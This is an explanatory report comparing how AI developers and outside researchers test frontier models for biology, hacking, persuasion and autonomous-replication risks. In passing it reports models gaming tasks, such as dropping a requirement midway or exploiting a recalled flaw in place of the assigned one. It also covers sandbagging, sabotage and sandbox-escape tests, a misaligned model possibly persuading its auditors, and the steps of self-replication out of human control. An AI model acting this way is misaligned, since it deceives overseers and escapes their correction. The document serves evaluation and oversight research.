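# Frontier AI risks that developers test without a shared benchmark

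## What does a system card report, and when is a benchmark shared?

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, test each new one for dangerous abilities before they release it. They check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a protected network, and whether it might work against the people who run it. The company then publishes a *system card*, a report on the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. Some companies call it a model card or a safety report. It has no standard format. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, is more than 190 pages long, while xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated April 7, is eight.

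Several developers run the same biology and hacking tests, written by outside groups, and publish the scores. Developers rely almost entirely on their own tests for persuasion, chemical and nuclear weapons, most kinds of sabotage, and autonomous replication (a model obtaining resources and running copies of itself without human help). A reader can therefore roughly compare two companies' models on a virology exam, but has no shared test for comparing how well they would run a covert propaganda campaign.

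### Frameworks and thresholds

A developer bases its system card on its *safety framework*, a policy that states which severe risks it tests for and how it responds when a model reaches a given level of capability. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework, and xAI, the maker of the Grok models, its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. A *threshold* is the level of capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards.

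Anthropic, for example, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new type of such weapon. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as a CB-1 model but not a CB-2 model, so it runs classifiers that block dangerous requests in real time, pays outsiders who find ways around them, and protects the model's weights from theft.

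Developers use test scores as one input when judging whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a card's headline scores need not settle its conclusion. For example, Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Claude Mythos 5, an older and larger sibling, on most of Anthropic's automated biology tests, yet Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in biology. Part of its evidence was a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One run of Opus 5 delivered 17 and dropped the selectivity requirement halfway through, while another delivered none and produced no output for the last eight hours. The experiment is weak evidence for ranking the two models because it had only three runs, two of them on an early version of Opus 5.

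In November 2026, the commentator thezvi made a related complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* about the card for Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. He agreed that the model falls short of CB-2 but wanted to know what higher number would have changed that conclusion. Some of the reasoning also appears outside the cards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers all the company's models and sets out the full argument for its risk estimates. Each new card then describes what the new model changes.

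### What the evidence consists of

Developers test models with fixed benchmarks, red-teaming and trials with people. A fixed benchmark is a set of tasks with a set way of grading them. It is easy to repeat, so a developer can run it on every version of a model and follow the trend. Once models answer nearly everything correctly, the benchmark can no longer tell them apart, which is called *saturation*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, reports that Astra scored 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects that old vulnerabilities in the training data inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from the following year, and used that to break in.

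*Red-teaming* is open-ended probing by experts who try to draw harmful help or behaviour from a model. Anthropic, which released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, had specialists work through weapons scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insight that only a world-leading expert could supply). The biologists' median was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. With so few reviewers and such different ratings, the result depends a good deal on who is on the panel. But red-teaming does catch problems that a multiple-choice test cannot. The reviewers found that some of the model's dose and yield figures were guesses, and that it abandoned some optimistic plans as soon as someone challenged them. Another company could not repeat the exercise and expect a comparable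 number, because the tasks and reviewers change.

Trials with people try to measure *uplift*, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other available resources. The cleanest design gives one group the model and another only the resources it would have had anyway, then compares their work. System cards often report trials that follow this design less strictly. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and the company Frontier Design Group formed five teams, each combining PhD-level biology expertise with skill in using language models, and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from the specialists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

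Seven of the nine participants said that they could not have done the task without the model. The exercise compared generalists with specialists, and every team had the model, so the participants' opinion is the only evidence of what either group could have done without it. In a later exercise with Mythos 5.2, according to the passages of the card that thezvi quotes, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said the same. Graders there also estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the previous model. This is closer to a measure of uplift than the participants' opinions are, but it is still an estimate.

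Trials and red-teaming are expensive, and developers skip them when they expect no surprises. Anthropic skipped both for chemical and biological risks on Opus 5 because it judged that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5. It resumed both for Mythos 5.1 less than six weeks later, so two system cards from the same company can rest on quite different evidence.

An *in-house evaluation* is a test that a developer builds or commissions for itself and that other developers do not run, even if outside scientists wrote the questions. Anthropic's long virology tasks are in-house evaluations, although the company developed them with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and two consultancies, Deloitte and Signature Science. Outside testers run their own tests on a model that the developer gives them access to. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less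 sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the outside testers for Mythos 5.2 were the UK AI Security Institute, a government body; Frontier Design; and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do.

Outside evaluators work under agreed terms. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September under an unpaid agreement, with ten business days of access and five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text. METR examined whether the model speeds up AI research and stated that it was not checking compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. This kind of independence makes a result more believable, but does not by itself make it comparable with anything in another company's system card.

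### How much has to match

A *shared benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with fixed grading whose results at least two developers report in their own system cards. Developers can share a benchmark to different degrees. They may use the same tasks, and may also use the same grading or the same *elicitation*, which is the prompts, tools, budget and model version a tester uses to draw out a model's best performance. A reader can trust the difference between two scores only when the tasks, grading and elicitation all match.

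Two tests with the same name are not necessarily a shared benchmark. Anthropic and OpenAI both report a test called AAV capsid packaging prediction, which both obtained from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. AAV stands for adeno-associated virus, a harmless virus used to carry DNA into patients' cells, and the capsid is its protein shell. In both companies' tests, the model predicts how well altered shells will package DNA, but the tests otherwise have little in common.

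Anthropic asked Opus 5 for the probability that each of 1,000 unpublished sequences would form a working shell, and gave it no measured results for any of them. The model had 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor and no internet. Anthropic scored it by AUROC, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen working shell above a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). OpenAI gave Astra 5,000 sequences with their measured results, plus web search and an ordinary processor, and asked it to predict packaging scores for 1,100 more. OpenAI scored the answers by Spearman correlation, which measures how closely the predicted order follows the true order (0 is no relation, 1 is a perfect match).

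The pass marks also differ. Opus 5 passed Anthropic's because, using only its own knowledge, it beat a simple use of ESM-2, a freely available protein model. Astra scored 0.528, below OpenAI's pass mark of 0.600, although it also far outscored a simple use of ESM-2, which scored 0.288. The two models therefore can't be ranked by which one passed. Neither card establishes whether Dyno drew both sets of sequences from the same pool. Even if it did, the developers set different problems, so these are two in-house evaluations by the definition above.

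ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, is closer to a shared benchmark. xAI and OpenAI both started from the same published questions. xAI kept the multiple-choice format, and Grok 4.20 scored 79%, level with the human baseline. OpenAI turned 108 of the questions into short written answers to make the test harder and more realistic, and Astra scored 41%. Some of the 38-point gap may reflect differences between the models, but most of it surely reflects the difference between recognising a right answer and producing one.

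### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best example of a shared benchmark is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio built with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. OpenAI describes a version with 322 questions that PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed. Each question presents a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and four to ten statements about it. The model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones, so guessing helps little. SecureBio tested 36 expert virologists, who averaged 22.1%.

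| Who took the test | Source and date | Score | What the developer counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 59% | Highest score among several versions of the model |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 56% | Comparison figure in the Opus 5 card |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September 2026 | 55.78% | Correct answers only |
| GPT-6 Astra, adjusted | OpenAI, September 2026 | 63.11% | Correct answers plus refusals |
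| Grok 4.20 | xAI, April 2026 | 54% | Final model before safeguards |
| Expert virologists | SecureBio | 22.1% | Mean of 36 people |

Astra has two scores because it declines to answer some of the questions. A refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer, and a determined user might find a way around it. OpenAI therefore also reports an upper bound that counts every refusal as a success. This adds 7.3 points to Astra's score, which is more than the 5 points separating Opus 5 and Grok 4.20, the models at either end of the table's unadjusted scores. The adjustment moves Astra from third of the four models to first.

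SecureBio also ran the test on Astra but handled refusals differently again, leaving those questions out of the count, and got 57.8%. Doing the same with OpenAI's two figures gives about 60% (55.78 divided by the 92.67% of questions that Astra did not refuse). The remaining difference of about two points must come from something other than the refusal rule, perhaps the pre-release version that SecureBio tested. SecureBio also called 57.8% the highest VCT score it had observed, about six weeks after Anthropic had published 59% for Opus 5. These claims don't contradict each other, because the scores come from different testers with different set-ups.

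Anthropic tests several *snapshots*, copies of the model saved at different points in training, along with a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. For each biology test, it reports the highest score that any of them reached. This is a reasonable way to estimate the most the model could do, but it also raises the reported score, because the highest of several noisy results tends to be a lucky one. xAI reports the final version's result unless it states otherwise, so a comparison of Opus 5 with Grok 4.20 is between the highest of several scores and what seems to be a single result.

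In September, Anthropic updated its own VCT software to support newer models' reasoning settings, and the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 reversed. Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55%, while Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%. Anthropic does not consider the changes meaningful, and that is probably right. But if a software update inside one company can reverse a ranking, gaps of the same size between companies carry very little information.

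Sampling error also makes the scores harder to compare. If we treat the 322 questions as a random sample of all the questions SecureBio might have written, a score of 55% has a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 322), or about 2.8 points. The usual 95% interval would extend 5.4 points either side, and every unadjusted model score in the table lies within it. Comparing models question by question would reduce the error, because models tend to find the same questions hard, but the developers publish only total scores.

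The VCT can establish that several companies' models have passed a human reference point, but it cannot rank those models. It is a shared benchmark with the same tasks and nearly the same grading, but each developer elicits its own model's answers. All four models score more than twice the experts' average, and no choice about refusals, snapshots or software comes near to closing a gap of more than 30 points. The developers use different pass marks, and every model clears both. Anthropic uses the experts' mean of 22.1%, while OpenAI uses 31%, its estimate of how an expert at the 80th percentile would score. xAI makes the fair point that such baselines probably understate what specialists can do on the exact problems they work on every day.

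### Which risks the frameworks name

Whether a shared test exists for a risk depends partly on whether developers regard it as a category they must measure. Developers' lists of these categories overlap but differ, and the lists have changed over time.

OpenAI's list changed the most. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote the framework to track only harms that are plausible, measurable, severe, new in kind, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Three categories met these criteria: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra against the same three categories. It rated the model "Critical",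 the higher of the framework's two levels, for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in that revision. It said that it would handle the risk through its rules for how models should behave, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Autonomous replication and nuclear and radiological risk became "research categories", along with long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) and the undermining of safeguards. OpenAI studies research categories but sets no thresholds for them, so a card cannot report that a model has crossed one. OpenAI can still test for these risks. Astra's card discusses sandbagging and sabotage while being monitored at length, and OpenAI presents this material as evidence on whether it can oversee the model, not as part of its threshold decisions.

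In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic applies its policy to chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in fields such as AI, energy and weapons development. A misaligned system pursues goals its developers did not intend and may hide this. The card covers hacking at length in a separate section and has no nuclear category.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework covers misuse for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also covers the acceleration of machine-learning research, and misalignment in which a model uses its reasoning to get around human control. xAI divides its Grok 4.20 card into malicious use, loss of control, and "dual-use" capabilities, which include CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation.

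Google DeepMind and xAI include persuasion as a category in their frameworks. OpenAI no longer does, and Anthropic tests for influence campaigns but doesn't make them one of its policy's thresholds. Only OpenAI lists autonomous replication by name, and it sets no threshold for it. "Nuclear" appears at Google DeepMind and xAI mainly as one letter of an abbreviation. All four companies name some form of sabotage or loss of control, but each defines its boundaries differently. Biology and hacking are the categories that all four treat as capabilities to measure, and they are also where shared tests have become established.

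### Who reports what

The table below covers the three developers whose VCT scores appear above. Anthropic's column is based on the system cards for Opus 5 (July 2026) and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), OpenAI's on the card for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), and xAI's on the card for Grok 4.20 (April 2026). "Nothing reported" means the developer presents no separate test of the capability or behaviour under that heading. Tests of whether a model refuses forbidden requests do not count.

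ExploitBench and ExploitGym qualify as shared because Anthropic and OpenAI both report them. CyBench, xAI's hacking test, qualifies because Anthropic reported it in 2025. OpenAI built MakeMeSay, xAI's persuasion test, and reported it in 2024, so it meets the definition only through reports more than a year apart. The chemistry part of WMDP, a public multiple-choice test, is not shared because xAI is the only one of these three developers that reports a score from it. OpenAI uses its biology tests as a stand-in for chemical weapons tests, reasoning that biological threats could do more harm. Anthropic's influence-campaign test appears again in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, so its results can be compared only between Claude models.

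| Risk category | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Shared benchmark (VCT); in-house evaluation; outside tester (Frontier Design Group) | Shared benchmark (VCT); in-house evaluation; outside tester (SecureBio) | Shared benchmark (VCT) |
| Hacking | Shared benchmark (ExploitBench, ExploitGym); outside tester (UK AI Security Institute) | Shared benchmark (ExploitBench, ExploitGym); in-house evaluation; outside tester (Irregular) | Shared benchmark (CyBench) |
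| Persuasion | In-house evaluation (influence campaigns) | Nothing reported | Shared benchmark, across a gap in time (MakeMeSay) |
| Autonomous replication | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |
| Chemical weapons | In-house evaluation (expert red-teaming, Mythos 5.1 only) | Nothing reported; biology tests stand in | Public benchmark that only xAI reports (WMDP Chem) |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |
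| Sabotage | In-house evaluation (SHADE-Arena, LinuxArena); outside tester (UK AI Security Institute) | In-house evaluation (OAI-repo Sabotage v2, Sneaky Sandbox Escape); outside tester (UK AI Security Institute) | In-house evaluation (audit tool built on Petri 2.0); outside tester (unnamed) |

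## How do developers test persuasion and manipulation?

To test persuasion, a developer has a model try to change what somebody believes, says or does. Google DeepMind defines manipulation more narrowly, as persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason, for instance by stoking fear or misrepresenting facts. Most tests can't distinguish the two, because a change of mind looks the same on a questionnaire whether a sound argument or a trick produced it.

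Anyone who tests persuasion or manipulation has to choose a persuader, a target, a comparison and a measure of success. OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind have each made different choices. Anthropic instead tests whether a model can run an influence campaign by itself.

| Test | Persuader and target | Comparison | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView (OpenAI, 2024) | Model replies to opinions that people posted online | Replies by human users | How often raters prefer the model's reply |
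| MakeMePay (OpenAI, 2024) | Model against model | Other OpenAI models | How often the target pays, and how much |
| MakeMeSay (OpenAI, 2024) | Model against GPT-4o | Other OpenAI models | Share of games won |
| MakeMeSay (xAI, 2026) | Model against Grok 3 Mini | Grok 4 | Share of games won |
| Human trials (Google DeepMind, 2025) | Model against paid participants | People who read flashcards; an earlier Gemini model | Odds of a changed belief or action |

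### OpenAI's early tests

OpenAI reported all three of its tests in the system card for its o1 model in December 2024, when persuasion was still a tracked category in its safety framework. One of them, ChangeMyView, is named after a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The model wrote replies to existing posts, and human raters scored them alongside replies from the forum's users. This compares the model directly with people, but the raters were not the people who had posted the opinions. They judged how persuasive a reply looked, and the test did not measure whether it changed the original poster's mind.

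In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist who tries to get money from another model, which plays the mark and has some to spend. In MakeMeSay, an attacker has a secret codeword and must get a defender to say it without using the word itself. If the codeword were "harbour", the attacker might chat about a seaside holiday and ask where the boats tie up. The attacker loses if the defender guesses the codeword or if the conversation runs out of turns first.

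Games between models are cheap, quick and easy to repeat, and nobody has to deceive a human volunteer. Their weakness is that the target is a language model. It may hand over imaginary money for reasons that would never persuade a person to hand over real money, and it may resist appeals that work very well on people.

### xAI's use of MakeMeSay

OpenAI has since dropped persuasion from its framework, but MakeMeSay is still in use because xAI adopted it. Otherwise, developers mostly test persuasion in their own ways. In the tests reported in its April 2026 Grok 4.20 card, xAI gave the attacker 15 turns and used a version of Grok 3 Mini without extended reasoning as the defender. Grok 4 won 13% of its games and Grok 4.20 won 8%.

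These figures can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, because a win rate depends on the defender as well as the attacker, and OpenAI's attackers played against GPT-4o. For example, if a more trusting defender made every attacker's odds of winning ten times better, Grok 4.20's win rate would rise from 8% to 47%, and Grok 4's from 13% to 60%. Nobody has published how much win rates differ between Grok 3 Mini and GPT-4o as defenders, and it is hard to guess even which is easier to beat. A weaker defender may be slower to work out the codeword, but it may also be slower to follow the attacker's hints. To compare a Grok model with an OpenAI model, someone would have to run both against the same defender.

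The comparison between the two Grok models is sounder, since both faced the same opponent, but xAI doesn't give the number of games. A five-point gap could easily be chance if each model played 100 games, but not if each played several thousand.

xAI argues that MakeMeSay is a particularly simple test of manipulation, so a model that does badly on it is unlikely to pose a serious persuasion risk. That would follow if the game measured a skill that persuaders need. It mostly measures the ability to steer a conversation without giving away a secret, and a model could be poor at that and still be very good at arguing for a tax cut. A low score could also mean that the model did not try hard. xAI ran the test without its safeguards, which helps, but its card gives no details of how it prompted the attacker.

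### Google DeepMind's trials with people

Of the four developers, only Google DeepMind has recent safety reports that include trials in which the model talks to people. It added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough that it could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects to revise it. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps manipulation as a category and adds lower warning levels for some risks, including weapons and misalignment, but not for manipulation.

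Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) describes the test behind the threshold. Google recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. 421 of them chatted with a model that had a list of manipulative techniques it could use and instructions to win them over to a given position. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Everyone rated their opinion before and after. Google also recorded whether they were willing to sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

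Google reports the results as odds ratios. If 30 of every 100 people who read the flashcards changed sides, the odds of changing would be 30 to 70. If 40 of every 100 people who talked to the chatbot did, the odds would be 40 to 60, and the odds ratio would be about 1.6. A ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot did no better than the flashcards. Less persuasive flashcards would raise the ratio even if the model stayed the same, so another developer would need to use the same flashcards and procedure to get comparable results.

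Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures. It used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two models did not differ significantly in how well they changed minds. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not near the threshold. The comparison with an earlier model is probably the most useful part of the trial, because the flashcards, recruitment and questions stay the same. But a trial of this kind with a few hundred people can miss a modest improvement.

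Google DeepMind later published a much larger version, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). It reported nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. They could then act on their choice, often at a cost. In the policy studies, for example, American participants could donate part of a $3 bonus to what they believed was a campaigning charity.

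A third of the participants read cards. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. The rest talked to a model that had the same goal but no instructions to manipulate, and that was told not to deceive. In the policy studies, an AI grader found at least one manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them and 8.8% of replies from the other model. Yet the two models did not differ significantly in how often they changed beliefs or behaviour on policy. This result suggests that counting tactics, though much cheaper than running a trial with thousands of people, is a poor substitute for it.

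The effects also varied by subject and country. In the finance studies, both versions of the model were more effective than the cards at changing people's allocations. On supplements, the version without explicit instructions was less effective than the cards at strengthening an opinion people already leaned towards. Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A trial of a few hundred British participants, like the one in the Gemini 3 Pro report, therefore can't show how the model affects people in general.

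In March 2026, Google DeepMind released everything needed to repeat the studies (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*). This is the most obvious candidate for a shared persuasion test, since another company would need only participants and a few weeks to run it. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra were both published months later, and neither reports a result from it.

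Gemini 4 Argon is Google's newest frontier model with a full report, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The summary quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* lists the capability levels that Google can't rule out the model approaching. These levels concern cyberattacks, biological weapons, and stealth combined with the model's awareness of its own situation, but not manipulation.

### Anthropic's influence-campaign test

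Anthropic's test, which it ran on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, measures how well a model can run a propaganda campaign, which is a different skill from persuading someone in a chat. Much of the work is logistics, such as choosing targets, managing fake accounts and keeping up a stream of posts. A model could do this competently with mediocre arguments, or argue brilliantly and still lose track of its accounts. The test is a sensible choice if the main worry is that one person could do the work of a whole propaganda office, but it can't measure how many readers the campaign would convince.

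### What independent experiments found

Outside researchers have measured one-to-one persuasion more thoroughly than any developer. The most demanding comparison with people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments that the UK AI Security Institute supported. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

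The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They picked the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion against the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
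| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Next, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their messages became longer and contained more facts, but the AI still led by 4.1 points. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The coached debaters tied with the AI only when the researchers limited its replies to roughly human length and speed.

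The researchers think the advantage comes from the quantity of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with a change of opinion.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, while professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

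This evidence also weakens xAI's inference from MakeMeSay. Grok 4.20, which won 8% of its word games, was one of six models that Hackenburg and colleagues used as persuaders. Their main results pool the models, so they don't show that Grok alone would have beaten the debaters. But the models persuaded people by making many claims in a conversation, a skill that a word game with a secret codeword hardly tests.

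*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, and the models as a group outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found that Claude Opus 4.6 consistently performed best among the models they tested. Anthropic, whose models ranked highest in both studies, does not report a test of one-to-one persuasion in its recent cards. Both studies used models from early 2026 or before, so the ranking may have changed.

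### How far the set-up decides the result

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared covert and open persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

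Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. In standard deviations, which express a change relative to how widely people's opinions vary, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36. Comparing headline numbers from different studies can mislead, because the open conversation was about 10 times as effective when measured in standard deviations but 21 times as effective in percentage points.

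The covert chatbot could only try to persuade users when its topic came up. Most people don't often discuss economic policy with an assistant, so part of the gap probably reflects how little persuasion they encountered rather than how weak the arguments were. A test that has people discuss the topic with a chatbot removes this obstacle and measures what a model can do with someone's full attention. Velez and colleagues conclude that such experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

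A model's persuasiveness also depends on its instructions and on whether it holds a conversation or writes a single message. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found in experiments that telling a model to argue for a side had a clear effect on opinion, while the model's ordinary, informational answers had no detectable effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a single message it had written, and that the difference was 52% for GPT-4.5.

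The measured effect also depends on when participants answer the final questionnaire. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their later participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A developer that measures opinion straight after the chat, as Google DeepMind does, gets a number several times larger than the lasting change.

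### Testing before release or monitoring after it

OpenAI's current position is in its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as a severe risk, but calls OpenAI's approach to it exploratory. It argues that many of these risks are best handled by measures such as monitoring after release, rather than by testing the model beforehand.

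The experiments support this argument, because if the same technology can move opinion by 1 point or by 21, a laboratory score does little to predict what will happen in an election. How many people a campaign reaches, and how often, may matter more than the quality of the model. Simon (2026) makes this case in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, arguing that winning someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, against $100 for traditional campaigning, which is a saving but not a dramatic one. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and finds no evidence that the strong effects in studies have carried over to the real world, although any campaign or intelligence agency can already use these models.

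Trials with people are also slow. Hackenburg and colleagues collected their data over seven months, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four months after they finished. Google DeepMind's results differed between countries and subjects, so a thorough test before release would need many trials.

Monitoring also has gaps. A developer can watch only the accounts on its own services. It can see that someone is mass-producing political messages, but not whether readers believed them. It also can't rely on the targets to report being misled. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Monitoring also starts late. If a new model were far more persuasive than the last, the developer would find out from its misuse, perhaps after the vote that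 the misuse was meant to sway.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a misaligned model could also use persuasion on its auditors. Auditors work with the model while the company is still deciding whether to release it, so monitoring customers' accounts would not protect them.

OpenAI's argument is strong against using a persuasion score to forecast political harm, but much weaker against using one to check whether a new model is more persuasive than the old one. Google DeepMind used its 610-person trial for that comparison, and the trial was small enough to run for every major release. Monitoring teams can also use test results to decide what to look for. If the AI's advantage comes from long, instant replies packed with claims, then accounts that send such replies to many strangers deserve attention first, and limiting the length and speed of replies might remove much of the advantage.

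OpenAI's framework also doesn't specify what monitoring should trigger. It describes three tiers of rising capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. Even if monitoring found alarming evidence about a model, OpenAI would have no defined level at which to conclude that the model had become too persuasive.

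## How do developers test whether a model could replicate on its own?

Replication should be easier to test than persuasion, because the targets are computers and testing doesn't require thousands of volunteers. Outside researchers have built several replication tests since 2023, but the Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI cards compared earlier report no such test.

To replicate without human help, a model has to complete several steps in a row. It has to get computing power, by paying for it or some other way. It has to obtain its own weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, and install them on new machines along with the software that lets it act. Then it has to keep those machines running and stay out of people's control. Failing at any step is enough to stop it, so a model that managed each of four steps 80% of the time would complete the whole sequence only 41% of the time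 (0.8⁴), if success at one step didn't affect its chances at the next.

### The first tests

ARC Evals, which later became METR, published its replication tests in 2023 in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. In that paper, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues defined a capability they called autonomous replication and adaptation. A model with this capability can make money, turn it into computing power, install and improve itself on new systems, and switch strategies when one fails. The definition doesn't require the model to steal its weights from its developer, because the researchers wanted the definition to remain useful if somebody else leaked or stole them.

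The team built four agents, three on OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each the same 12 tasks. Easier tasks included finding a password in a file system, while harder ones included installing a language model on a rented server and obtaining a consenting student's login with a deceptive email. A person graded each run as complete, partially complete or not complete. Overseers overrode refusals because the team wanted to measure what the agents were able to do.

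The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the email task, one agent researched a different person with the same name as the target. The team had chosen tasks it believed were easier than replication, so it could reasonably conclude that these agents were far from replicating. It also warned that the tests gave little assurance about the next generation of models.

Google DeepMind followed in 2024 with a set of "self-proliferation" tasks. It graded models from 0 to 4 but did not set a danger threshold in advance, and on some tests even a perfect result would have scored well below 4. TakeoverBench's *RepliBench* page, part of an unofficial tracker of dangerous capabilities, notes that both early suites had only a few tasks, which makes it hard to track progress quantitatively.

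### RepliBench

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a much larger test, *RepliBench*, which divides replication into obtaining the weights, installing them on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping hold of those computers while avoiding human control (persistence). It has 20 families of tasks. AISI's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another. AISI ran the tests in sealed-off environments and, where it could, simulated outside services such as cloud providers and payment companies.

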